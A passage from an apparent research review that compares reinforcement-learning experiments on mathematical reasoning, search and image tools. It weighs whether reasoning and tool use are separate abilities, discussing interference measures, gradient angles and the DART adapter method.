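| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, base models often caught up with trained ones or overtook them when both had many attempts. Here the text-only model never caught up. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts amount to just two and three problems, and Omni-MATH-512 is the better evidence. On that set, 15.4 percent were solvable only with Python and 1.8 percent only without it.

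Lin and Xu tested whether the advantage comes from Python doing the arithmetic. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 to 5 by how much of it a standard algorithm would solve. The advantage was largest on the problems with the highest ratings. But the model with Python was still ahead by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts on problems rated 2.5 or lower, which depend mostly on mathematical insight.

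Its solutions suggest why. One problem was to count the pairs of numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon fits inside a circle. The model used the geometry to derive an equation with no neat solution, then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs and found 940. On another problem, it tested special cases in Python, which supported a guess that it then justified with algebra. In both solutions the thinking and the computing depend on each other, which is some support for treating them as one activity. However, the low-rated problems still have answers that a program can check, so they leave more room for numerical experiments than proof problems would.

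A bigger weakness of the table is that the model with Python had gone through extra reinforcement learning and the text-only model had not, so the gaps combine the effects of the tool and the training. Lin and Xu did train a text-only model for comparison, but the pass@k results don't include it. The results also omit the model with Python but without the extra training, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the tool alone.

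### Having a tool, learning to use it, and being an agent

The theorems have the same limitation by design. They compare one language model with and without a tool, so they describe what the model and software can do together. They don't show whether practice with tools changes how the model reasons. The joint-training argument is about what happens to the weights, and both theorems would hold if the weights never changed.

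In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of training, because they gave the model the same search tool before and after reinforcement learning. Their measure adds a limit of $T$ tool rounds to the usual $k$ attempts. With $T = 0$ it reduces to ordinary pass@k, so text-only reasoning is again the special case. The number of rounds matters for questions such as the nationality of a film's director. The model has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so repeating a single search many times doesn't help.

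Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, then gave the trained and original models 64 attempts at each new question. On 100 questions that required chained searches, the trained model solved 81 and the original solved 77. They conclude that training expanded what the agent could do. The evidence for this is weak, since the trained model solved five questions that the original didn't and missed one that the original solved. If training made no difference and each of those six questions was equally likely to favor either model, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. On a single attempt, the original model did slightly better, at 36.3 percent against 33.5 percent. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, each model solved 84.

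Access to a tool therefore shouldn't count as skill in using it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes adding tool use to a model that already reasons well as "not straightforward", because it means reshaping habits that are largely fixed. Lin and Xu found such habits in their model, which typically wrote about 4,000 tokens on 2025 AIME problems before it first ran code, and ran code only 1.3 times per problem on average. They then adjusted the advantage so that correct attempts counted for more if they used code early. After this change, the model first ran code at about 1,000 tokens and averaged 3.3 runs per problem, but its accuracy stayed the same. Training had changed how the model used its tool without making it better at mathematics.

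Agency requires more than skilled use of a calculator. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) borrows a distinction from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. An epistemic action improves one's information, like turning a Rubik's Cube over to see the other side, while a pragmatic action changes the situation itself, like twisting a face of the cube. Running Python on a mathematics problem is epistemic, since it leaves the problem unchanged. Agency includes pragmatic actions, such as editing a file or sending a message. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) points out that agency also takes many steps, whereas tool use is often a single call.

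Lin and Xu extend their argument informally to search engines, external memory and interactive environments. They reason that an environment's response is like an oracle's output, because a model that can't act would have to guess it. This is a fair point about what an agent can observe, but it doesn't show that the agent will choose its actions well, or that it can learn to.

### Which step earned the reward

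The case that acting is a different learning problem from reasoning is strongest for learning to choose actions well. This training requires determining which parts of an attempt caused it to succeed or fail, a problem known as credit assignment. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the subject, Zhang (2026) calls the shift from reasoning to agency "a qualitative leap" in the complexity of the learning problem.

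The most visible difference is length. The survey gives these typical ranges:

| Task | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000 to 30,000 or more | 20–100 steps |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 | 10–30 turns |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000 to 500,000 or more | 20–100 turns or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100 turns |

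Under GRPO, if an agent edits the wrong file at turn 3, then takes 40 sensible actions and fails the final test, every turn gets the same penalty. Training needs many attempts to single out turn 3 as the mistake, and long attempts take a lot of compute to collect.

It is unclear how much worse this gets with length. The survey estimates in one passage that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker over 100 turns, but later says that no general rule based on length alone holds. Tasks also differ in length only by degree. The survey counts about as many decision points in a hard mathematics problem as in a software repair, although a proof step and a terminal turn are not quite equivalent. If length were the only obstacle, it would be too strong to call the difference "qualitative".

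A better reason for the word is that trainers often can't replay an agent's choices. In mathematics, they can copy a solution up to some step, have the model finish it several times, and count the successes. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before a step and only two of eight from just after it, the step was probably a mistake. VinePPO, one of the methods in the survey, works roughly this way. To do the same for an agent, trainers have to restore the environment, but a web page may have changed, and an email can't be unsent. After an irreversible action, they can't test the alternative unless they saved a copy of the environment beforehand, which is possible for a test machine but not for the live internet.

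Partial observation causes a different problem, which more data can't always fix. Zhang proves this with a small abstract example, illustrated here by an agent that manages a server. Half the time the server is overloaded, which the agent can see on its screen, and it restarts the server in exactly those cases. Every attempt succeeds. The training log records the agent's commands and the outcomes but not the screen. If an overloaded server needs a restart and a healthy one is unharmed by it, restarting helps on average. If an overloaded server would have recovered anyway and a restart would break a healthy one, restarting hurts. Both possibilities produce the same log, so no method that uses only the log can tell whether restarting helps or hurts.

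Intermediate steps are also harder to check. A line of algebra can be checked as soon as the model writes it, but the value of a search query depends on the results it returns. Developers have responded with new ways of estimating how much each step contributes. AgentPRM trains a separate network to predict how well an attempt is going, which avoids replaying the environment. SWEET-RL gives its judging network information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer. These methods change the estimates but still aim to maximize expected reward, so the special-case argument and the "qualitative leap" are compatible.

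They also suggest that whether trainers can replay and check a task matters more than whether it uses tools. Zhang describes the contrasts between reasoning and tool use as tendencies. A Python interpreter usually gives the same output for the same code, so a mathematics problem with Python is almost as easy to replay and check as one without. The search tool in Zhai and colleagues' experiment also always returned the same paragraphs for the same query. An essay question needs no tools, yet no program can reliably check the answer. Learning is hard when a task is long and trainers can't replay or verify it, and much of what OpenAI's third level describes, such as days of work on someone's behalf, is of that kind. Strong agents might therefore arrive after strong reasoners because their training signal is poorer, even if acting well required no ability that reasoning lacks.

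## Experiments that train reasoning and tool use together

In March and April 2025, three groups studied what a model does when it has a tool and its reward depends only on the final answer. They used tasks that are easy to replay and check, such as math problems with a Python interpreter and factual questions with a search engine over a fixed copy of Wikipedia. All three groups trained reasoning and tool calls in the same trajectories.

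### Rewarding only the final answer

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) started from small base models that specialize in mathematics. They gathered competition problems, removed proofs and anything else a program couldn't mark, and kept 28,740. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. By default, it could run only one block of code per attempt, and if the code failed, it saw the last line of the error message.

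In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) used a larger model that could already follow instructions. Before reinforcement learning, they gave it a cold start by training it to imitate long written solutions to mathematics problems, in which they had replaced the hand calculations with code and its output.

The third experiment is Search-R1. Jin and colleagues trained on questions from two datasets and tested on those two and five others.

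| | Li and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B, base |
| Supervised examples of tool use | None | Yes | None |
| Tool | Python, one call | Python, several calls | Search over 2018 Wikipedia |
| Reward | 1 if correct, −1 if not | 1 if correct, −1 if not | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 |
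| Test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | Seven question-answering datasets |
| Reinforcement learning without the tool | About 29% | 40.0% | 27.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the tool | 43.3% | 67.0% | 43.1% |

Like Lin and Xu's results, the last two rows don't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training. The first column also covers only the exam's 30 problems. Li and colleagues took one answer to each, so a lead of 14 points is about four problems. Feng and colleagues averaged the results of 32 attempts at each problem.

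Feng and colleagues also tested their model with the interpreter after the cold start alone and again after reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 40.9 to 67.0 percent on the 2024 exam and from 34.5 to 49.3 percent on the 2025 exam. These gains come from training, since the model had the same interpreter both times.

For search, the nearest equivalent is a standard pipeline that retrieves passages once, using the question as the query, and gives them to a model without this training. It averaged 30.4 percent, against 43.1 for the trained model that wrote its own queries. Some of that difference may have little to do with searching, because training on the same questions without a search engine raised an instruction-tuned version of the model from 18.1 to 27.1 percent, perhaps partly by teaching it to phrase answers as exact-match scoring requires.

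The smaller model in Search-R1 provides better evidence about the proposed stages of AI capability. On the four of seven datasets whose questions require combining several facts, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged about 36 percent with search and 22 percent without. The 3-billion-parameter base model averaged about 17 percent with search and 19 percent without, so search did not help it. On the three datasets of simpler questions, search raised the smaller model's average from about 28 to 48 percent, so it could look up a fact but apparently could not chain lookups together.

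This is some support for putting reasoning below agency, since planning a second search around the result of the first takes some reasoning. But the instruction-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter model averaged about 25 percent on the harder questions with search and 18 percent without it. Starting from that version was enough for search to help, so size was not the only obstacle.

### Habits that nobody rewarded

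All three models used their tool more as training went on, although none was rewarded for using it. In ToRL, the share of responses that contained code rose from 40 to 80 percent in the first 100 steps, and more of the code ran without errors. By the end of training, ReTool's model was writing code for nearly 98 percent of the problems. Its programs had almost five times as many lines as before reinforcement learning, and the first program came earlier in the response. Search-R1's responses became shorter for about 100 steps, as the model dropped filler words, and then longer as it searched more often.

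Li and colleagues also included code quality in the reward by taking off half a point when an attempt contained code that wouldn't run. Accuracy did not improve. They suspect the penalty pushed the model toward programs so simple that they would run without errors but not be useful.

More surprisingly, ReTool's responses shrank by about 40 percent, from roughly 10,000 tokens to 6,000, whereas training on text alone made DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers much longer. One of Feng and colleagues' examples suggests why. The problem asks for the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, and then for the sum of its first digit and the number formed by the other three. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked through the remainders by hand and settled on 5624, which has the required property but isn't the largest number that does. Afterwards,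 the model wrote a loop that tried the digits from highest to lowest, found 5694 and gave the correct answer, 699.

It is hard to say whether the second solution shows better reasoning. Recognizing that the problem was small enough to search exhaustively took insight, but the search skipped the number theory that the problem was presumably meant to test. The model's higher AIME score could therefore come from better reasoning or from learning which reasoning it can avoid.

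Both mathematics models also learned to repair their code. In one ReTool attempt, after the interpreter reported an undefined function, the model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and produced a corrected program. Feng and colleagues say the training data contained no explicit examples of such repairs. But the model was already writing "Wait, no" and redoing its algebra before reinforcement learning, so the habit was not entirely new. It seems to have learned to respond to error messages the way it already responded to suspected mistakes in its own reasoning. Li and colleagues describe similar cases in a model that had no cold start, including one in which the model solved a problem in prose, ran code that gave a different result, and revised its answer.

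These examples are hand-picked, but they matter for the argument against separate stages. The models were rewarded only for their mathematics, yet they learned to act, read the results and change course, which is part of what agency means here.

### Whether a model has to be shown how to use a tool

ToRL's model had no supervised phase, but 40 percent of its responses contained code at the start of training. The model's instructions were to combine reasoning with programs, and it had evidently seen enough code before reinforcement learning to comply much of the time. Training then had successful examples to reinforce. The early use of code points to this simpler explanation over the idea that tool use grows out of reasoning once a tool is available, which the lack of a supervised phase might suggest.

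The search experiments fit this explanation. Jin and colleagues' base models began with only a written description of the search format. Instruction-tuned models performed better at the start and learned faster, but both kinds finished with similar training rewards. *ReSearch* (2025) describes another model that learned through GRPO to reason with search, without any supervised reasoning steps to imitate.

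Reinforcement learning works less well on its own when the tools are numerous and unfamiliar. In *MEDVISTAGYM*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 tools for answering questions about medical images, including programs that outline organs, sharpen blurred scans and look up drugs. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 54.66 percent on six benchmarks without the tools and 38.88 percent with them. Reinforcement learning with the tools but no cold start raised the average to 50.74 percent, still below the untrained model's score without tools. When a cold start came before reinforcement learning, the model reached 63.09 percent.

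Whether a developer has to demonstrate tool use depends largely on how often the model already makes useful calls. Above some rate, reinforcement learning can improve its tool use without demonstrations. This threshold differs from the one between OpenAI's levels 2 and 3 because it concerns familiarity with a particular tool. A model could reason very well and still fall below it for a tool it had never seen.

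Demonstrations also vary in what they teach. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on ReTool's converted solutions and another on complete records of tool use. On the 2025 AIME, before any reinforcement learning, the first averaged 3.65 percent and the second 29.79 percent. The researchers' explanation is that pasting code into a finished solution shows how to call a tool but not when or why to call it, or what to do if the call fails. If they are right, a model that can reason and knows the format of a tool call still has to learn how to use the tool.

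Yu and colleagues also found that the same data and algorithm steadily improved the 4-billion-parameter model, while the average reward of an older 7-billion-parameter model stayed near zero. The older model started improving when they removed the problems it always or never solved and adjusted the difficulty of the rest.

An experiment at Amazon trained tool use before reasoning, the reverse of the order in OpenAI's ladder. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model tools to zoom into an image, rotate it, flip it and draw on it. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model often ignored the tools and guessed from the original image. They therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewarded only good tool use, such as zooming in on the right object or turning a page upright. The second rewarded only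 correct answers and let the model choose whether to use the tools.

On questions about scanned documents, many of them rotated or flipped, the two-stage model scored 77.3 percent, the model trained on answers alone scored 62.6 percent, and the model rewarded for tool use and answers at the same time scored 58.1 percent. The test suits the two-stage method because a rotation tool can turn sideways pages upright, and the differences on other tests were mostly smaller. On questions about tables, the model trained on answers alone did slightly better than the two-stage model (70.6 against 70.2 percent).

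A model can therefore learn to use tools first, and sometimes this works better. This doesn't show that agency can come before reasoning, because the model could already reason about images to some degree when the first stage began. But it does weaken one argument for the ladder's order, that developers train reasoning first because nothing else works.

### Separating the tool from the training

More recent experiments vary the tool and the training independently. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, published in August, used a number game called Countdown, in which a player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, 99, 11, 46 and 48 make 44 as (99 − 11) ÷ (48 − 46). They trained models with and without a calculator, and tested each on 1,024 new problems before and after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. These are the shares solved on a single attempt:

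| | Supervised examples only | After reinforcement learning | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without calculator | 26.4% | 50.6% | 24.2 points |
| With calculator | 35.8% | 56.6% | 20.8 points |
| Gain from calculator | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | |

The calculator helped slightly less after reinforcement learning than before. It should have helped more if practicing reasoning and tool use together made each more valuable. The gains from training and from the calculator look roughly additive here, as one would expect if the two were separate.

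A calculator is of little use in Countdown, however, because it can't choose which numbers to combine, which is the hard part of the game. After training, the model called the calculator only about once per attempt. In the one success that Xu and Wang print in full, the model found the solution for 99, 11, 46 and 48 in prose and then used the calculator to confirm it.

Xu and Wang's results also indicate that reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Their best method, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO that discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail. It raised the share of problems solved on one attempt from 35.8 to 66.0 percent, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 73.7 to 76.6 percent. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in text-only training, so giving the model a tool did not by itself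 lead reinforcement learning to produce new solutions.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the effects of tool and training in a different way. They trained two models to answer questions about detailed images with a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. At 21 points during training they tested each model twice, once with the tool and once without. This splits any change in accuracy into two parts:

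$$f_{\text{w}}(t) = f_{\text{wo}}(t) + \Delta_{\text{tool}}(t)$$

Here $f_{\text{w}}(t)$ is the change in accuracy with the tool by step $t$, $f_{\text{wo}}(t)$ is the change without it, and $\Delta_{\text{tool}}(t)$ is the change in the tool's advantage. Suppose a model goes from 50 to 65 percent with the tool and from 50 to 60 percent without it. Ten of the 15 points are then improvements in the model itself, and five come from using the tool better.

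Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over the whole of training, ignoring plus and minus signs. The tool's part made up 30 percent of the total for Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with this tool, and 22 percent for Qwen3-VL, which had. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it, so the 22 percent reflects a shrinking advantage from the tool, and training mainly made the model need the tool less.

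A control experiment by Ma and colleagues is evidence against the idea that using a tool teaches a model to see better. They repeated the training without the tool and then tested the models without it. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for the version trained with the tool, and Qwen3-VL reached 67.8 percent, compared with 68.1 percent. The models improved because they practiced answering questions about images, and having a tool during practice made almost no difference.

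Before training, Qwen2.5-VL did worse with the tool (42.2 percent) than without it (48.4 percent). Training changed the tool's effect mainly by reducing this harm, and the model made little progress on questions it still couldn't answer without the tool. Ma and colleagues examined a sample of these questions that the model also got wrong with the tool available. They judged that it should have used the tool in 82 of the 100 failures where it hadn't. In the 99 failures where it had used the tool, it cropped the wrong area in 52 and cropped the right area but still answered incorrectly in 37. They conclude that such training teaches models to "coexist safely with tools rather than master them."

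The medical experiment points the other way. Lu and colleagues trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter model with different parts of the method missing:

| Training | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 54.38% | 56.70% |
| Reinforcement learning | 52.68% | 63.09% (full method) |

Reinforcement learning improved on the cold start by more than six points when the model had tools, but did not improve on it without them. Unlike the calculator in Countdown, these tools seem to become more useful with reinforcement learning, as one would expect if reasoning and tool use developed together.

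The scores on individual benchmarks make this much less convincing. About three quarters of the full method's lead over reinforcement learning without tools comes from SLAKE, a set of radiology questions on which the full method scored 81.36 percent and the version without tools scored 35.00 percent. The two versions tied on two of the other five benchmarks. The untrained model had scored 43.06 percent on SLAKE, so the version without tools got worse on a dataset it had trained on. That looks more like a problem with the comparison than a measure of what tools contribute. An appendix also conflicts with the main results, giving much lower scores for the partial versions, including 33.29 percent for reinforcement learning without tools. The reward included a bonus for correct answers that used a tool, so the model's tool use did not arise from rewarding answers alone.

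### From a few tool calls to an agent

Joint training in these experiments produced models that reason and use tools, so one process can teach both. The experiments also show that reasoning can improve without tools. Countdown accuracy nearly doubled with no calculator, and Feng and colleagues' text-only training, which had its own cold start, raised their model's AIME score from 26.7 to 40.0 percent. The experiments do not establish whether tool use needs reasoning.

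These experiments don't include a model that becomes good at acting while its reasoning stays weak. Rewarding correct answers can't easily produce one, because it encourages both the tool calls and any reasoning that leads to those answers. Dong and colleagues' first stage comes closest, since it rewarded only tool use, but it lasted just 200 steps. Testing the ladder's order would require running such a stage for much longer, on a model chosen for its poor reasoning, to see how good it could get at using tools.

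All the models were also small by current standards, and they made few tool calls. Li and colleagues limited theirs to one call, partly because calls slowed training. Allowing one call doubled the time for a training step, from 118 to 237 seconds. Allowing a second raised average accuracy by about two points and increased the time to 288 seconds. Dong and colleagues' model averaged 3.4 calls per question during training, more than most comparable systems.

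More tool calls would not necessarily bring these models closer to agency. Yu and colleagues found that models that made fewer, more deliberate calls did better than those that called tools often. The kind of action matters too. Searching, calculating and cropping a picture are epistemic actions, which only gather information. None of these tasks tested whether a model could keep pursuing a goal for days or avoid irreversible mistakes.

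## Experiments that measure interference between reasoning and tool use

Reasoning and tool use interfere if training them together leaves one or both weaker than training them separately. Interference would be evidence that they are distinct abilities, and it would mean that laboratories lose some performance by training them jointly. The experiments with mathematics, search and images could not test for interference because each model used one set of weights for both abilities.

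Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ToRL, test directly whether reasoning and tool use interfere with each other in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*. They conclude that the two abilities compete, based on a statistical measure of interaction, a comparison of gradients, and a training method that keeps the two apart and scores higher. The measure and the gradients are weaker evidence than they first appear. The training method is stronger evidence, although its lead depends on the baseline.

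### Training on one kind of token at a time

Most of the experiments use Search-R1's task of answering factual questions with a search engine. Li and colleagues count the text of a search query as tool use and every other token the model writes as reasoning. In the Eiffel Tower example, the decision to search, the reading of the passage and the final answer would all count as reasoning.

This definition of tool use is narrow, and it covers even less of agency. Much of what an agent does is decide when to act and how to respond to the result, and this definition classifies those decisions as reasoning.

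The policy gradient is a sum with one term per token, so a program can remove the terms for reasoning tokens or query tokens by multiplying them by zero, as Jin and colleagues did with search results. One model can then learn only from its reasoning and another only from its queries, while both still write complete attempts.

The untrained base model and an ordinary jointly trained model bring the number of variants to four. Li and colleagues create two more by having two models answer questions together. In one, the base model reasons and the query-trained model writes the searches. In the other, the reasoning-trained model reasons and the base model writes the searches.

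Each variant answers each question 50 times. If $s$ is the share of correct answers, its log odds, or logit, is $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, which is zero at 50 percent and grows without limit as $s$ approaches 100 percent. Li and colleagues treat the log odds as a sum of six contributions: one each for the base model, tool use and reasoning, and one for each pair of these trained in the same weights. The six variants give six equations, which they solve for these contributions separately for each question.

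The contribution for reasoning and tool use together, $\lambda_{23}$, measures the interference between them. When it is negative, the jointly trained model does worse than the separate gains from the two abilities would predict. It was negative on most questions for two sizes of Qwen2.5 and for Llama-3.1-8B. The contributions that pair the base model with either ability were mostly positive.

### What a negative interaction can mean

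Li and colleagues do not write out a formula for the interaction, but subtracting their equations from one another gives it:

$$\lambda_{23} = \text{logit}(s_{\text{joint}}) - \text{logit}(s_{\text{tool}}) - \text{logit}(s_{\text{reasoning}}) + \text{logit}(s_{\text{base}})$$

The hybrids have dropped out, so the result depends only on the four models that answer on their own.

Suppose, in a hypothetical example not taken from the paper, that the base model answers a question correctly 50 percent of the time, each specialized model 80 percent and the jointly trained model 90 percent. The logits are 0, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.20, so the interaction is 2.20 − 1.39 − 1.39 + 0, or about −0.58. Li and colleagues would count this as interference, even though the joint model is the most accurate of the four. The interaction is zero only when the gains in odds multiply. Each kind of training alone raised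 the odds of a correct answer from 1:1 to 4:1, so the joint model would need odds of 16:1, and any joint accuracy below 94.1 percent makes the interaction negative.

A joint model can gain less than the sum of the gains from training each ability separately, because the two abilities fix some of the same failures. Suppose a poor query returns a passage that only hints at the answer. A better reasoner could infer the answer from the hint, and a better query would have found it directly, but a model with both improvements still gains only one correct answer. The interaction can also be negative because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If the base model always fails a question and the reasoning-only, tool-only and joint models always answer it correctly, the interaction is strongly negative even though the joint model makes no errors on it.

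Li and colleagues found that negative values were concentrated on questions with high accuracy, which either ability could solve alone, and that positive values were more common on questions that needed both. They see this as a sign of where interference occurs, but overlap between the two abilities and a ceiling on accuracy would produce the same pattern.

Fifty answers are also too few to trust the result for a single question. In the example above, sampling error in the interaction has a standard deviation of about 0.74, which is larger than the interaction itself. But chance is unlikely to produce a majority of negative values across many questions, so the pattern is probably real even if its cause is unclear. A more direct test would be to count how often the joint model scores below the better of the two specialized ones.

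The closest similar measurement is in *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026), which took finished Search-R1 models and had each one write attempts jointly with the model it was trained from. The two models divided four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the query, and giving the final answer. Testing all 16 divisions showed how much using the trained model in each role adds, alone and in combination with other roles.

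Chandradevan and colleagues did not group the roles as Li and colleagues do, but their published numbers allow that grouping. The table separates query writing from the other three roles and shows gains over the untrained model, in percentage points, on 1,000 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

| Model | Only query writing trained | Only the other roles trained | All roles trained | Interaction |
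|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 2.5 | 27.2 | 29.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 3.6 | 20.0 | 19.5 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 3.6 | 21.0 | 22.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 2.4 | 20.2 | 31.6 | +9.0 |

The three Qwen models have negative interactions, though one is well within the measurement noise of about a point. Chandradevan and colleagues interpret negative interactions as overlap, with one trained role partly substituting for another. These results can't show that joint training did worse than separate training would have, because all the trained roles come from the same jointly trained model. The Llama model's interaction is strongly positive, so its trained queries help much more when the trained model also fills the other roles. The signs are the same on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts.

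Query writing by itself also contributed little, at most about 16 percent of the total gain in the models that Chandradevan and colleagues tested. If the same is true of Li and colleagues' models, what Li and colleagues call tool use is a small part of what training improved.

### Gradients at right angles

Li and colleagues examined gradients to find the cause of the negative interactions. For each question, they generated 16 attempts and computed one gradient from the reasoning tokens and another from the query tokens. Gradients from the same type of token pointed in similar directions across attempts, but the reasoning and query gradients were nearly at right angles to each other. They argue that averaging the two moves the model in a compromise direction that suits neither ability.

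How costly is the compromise? The paper does not calculate this, but for small steps it takes only a little geometry. Let $g_r$ and $g_a$ be the gradients for reasoning and tool use, equally long and at right angles. A step along their average is at 45 degrees to both. Compared with a step of the same length in its own best direction, reasoning gets this fraction of the improvement:

$$\frac{g_r\cdot(g_r+g_a)}{\lVert g_r\rVert\,\lVert g_r+g_a\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

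Tool use also gets 71 percent of its full improvement, so both abilities improve, but more slowly than they could. A step 1.41 times as long would give each its full improvement. Plain gradient ascent already takes a joint step of that length, because the policy gradient adds the two directions together. Right angles between the directions are therefore not enough to show damage, though longer steps could still cause problems that this calculation leaves out.

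*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), a paper on training one model for several tasks, defines gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Its method removes these conflicts and leaves gradients at right angles unchanged. But *ForkMerge* (2023) found no strong correlation between conflicting gradients and one task making another worse, and reports that the harm can be more severe when the gradients agree closely. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) also found that conflicts do not correlate well with final performance.

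The calculation changes if the gradients differ in length. If the reasoning gradient is three times as long, reasoning gets 95 percent of its best improvement and tool use only 32 percent. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, describe an imbalance that could have this effect. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, only about 4 percent of the tokens their 3-billion-parameter model wrote were actions. They reduced the weight of the reasoning tokens in training and gave extra weight to actions the model was unsure about, and the success rate rose from 26.2 to 37.5 percent. Joint training may therefore improve acting less because reasoning takes up so much of the text, and a developer can correct that by reweighting the tokens while keeping both abilities in one model.

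### DART: separate weights for reasoning and queries

If sharing weights between reasoning and tool use does cause harm, giving each its own weights should help. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already proposed a similar separation, with one model to reason and another to process its tool calls and their results. Li and colleagues separate the two inside one model, with a method they call Disentangled Action-Reasoning Tuning (DART).

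DART freezes the original weights and adds two small adapters, one for reasoning and one for queries. Each adapter is a pair of thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product adjusts the output of a layer. If $W$ is the layer's frozen weight matrix and $h$ is its input, then the output is

$$h' = Wh + B_uA_uh$$

where $u$ is the type of token the model is writing. When the model writes the marker that opens a query, the program switches to the query adapter, and afterwards it switches back. The reward is the same as before, but each adapter learns only from its own tokens.

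These are the average percentages of exactly correct answers. The first five rows cover seven question-answering datasets, and the last row covers four.

| Starting model | Search-R1 | DART | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 33.6 | 39.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 30.3 | 40.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 39.6 | 42.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0 | 41.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 44.3 | 46.4 | 2.1 |
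| Qwen3-14B, base | 48.0 | 49.7 | 1.7 |

DART also did better when Li and colleagues gave both systems the same retrieved passages, so its advantage did not come only from better searching. In another test, DART's searches found a passage containing the answer more often than Search-R1's did.

A single adapter with as many parameters as DART's two combined scored about the same as Search-R1, so extra parameters don't explain DART's improvement. DART nearly equaled a system of two complete models, one for reasoning and one for queries. Results were similar on six sets of questions that models answered by writing database queries. The fully shared model and the single adapter both averaged 71.6 percent, and DART and the two-model system both averaged 73.1 percent.

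These results compare final scores, so they don't depend on the interaction formula or the angle between gradients. They are evidence that sharing weights lowered scores in these training runs, but it may have done so only by slowing learning. The runs lasted only 100 updates, so a method that learns more from each update would finish ahead even if the other could eventually catch up.

### Better results with shared weights

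The size of DART's lead over Search-R1 depends on the Search-R1 result used for comparison. In Li and colleagues' table, the row for the 3-billion-parameter instruct model matches a row in *Search and Refine During Think* (2025) to the third decimal on all seven datasets. Two separate training runs are unlikely to agree this closely, so the numbers probably come from earlier work.

Other groups got higher scores with the same method. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, retrained Search-R1 from that starting model and reached 37.4 percent. The difference is larger on HotpotQA for the 3-billion-parameter base model. Li and colleagues report 26.5 percent for Search-R1 and 39.9 for DART, but the public Search-R1 model scored 38.9 when Chandradevan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 of the questions. Jin and colleagues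 reported 43.1 percent for their 7-billion-parameter base model, which is higher than DART's 41.6, although they used proximal policy optimization and Li and colleagues used GRPO.

Two changes to the training method match or beat DART without separating the weights. *Search and Refine During Think* has the model refine what it retrieves as it reasons. Liu and colleagues instead change how training assigns credit. Under GRPO, a search that finds the right passage gets a negative advantage if the model then misreads it. In their Search-R1 run, 38 to 51 percent of the tokens in searches leading up to the answer's first appearance belonged to attempts that ended in a wrong answer. Their correction reduces the penalty for the useful search and increases it for the wrong answer, changing each token's advantage by at most 10 percent.

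| Method, starting from Qwen2.5-3B | Weights for reasoning and queries | Instruct | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, as listed by Li and colleagues | Shared | 33.6% | 30.3% |
| Search-R1, as retrained by Liu and colleagues | Shared | 37.4% | – |
| *Search and Refine During Think* | Shared | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| DART | Separate | 39.9% | 40.5% |
| Credit correction by Liu and colleagues | Shared | 43.1% | – |

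The groups used different training settings, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, scores like DART's clearly don't require separate weights. The credit correction also raised the average of a larger, 30-billion-parameter model from 46.3 to 52.6 percent.

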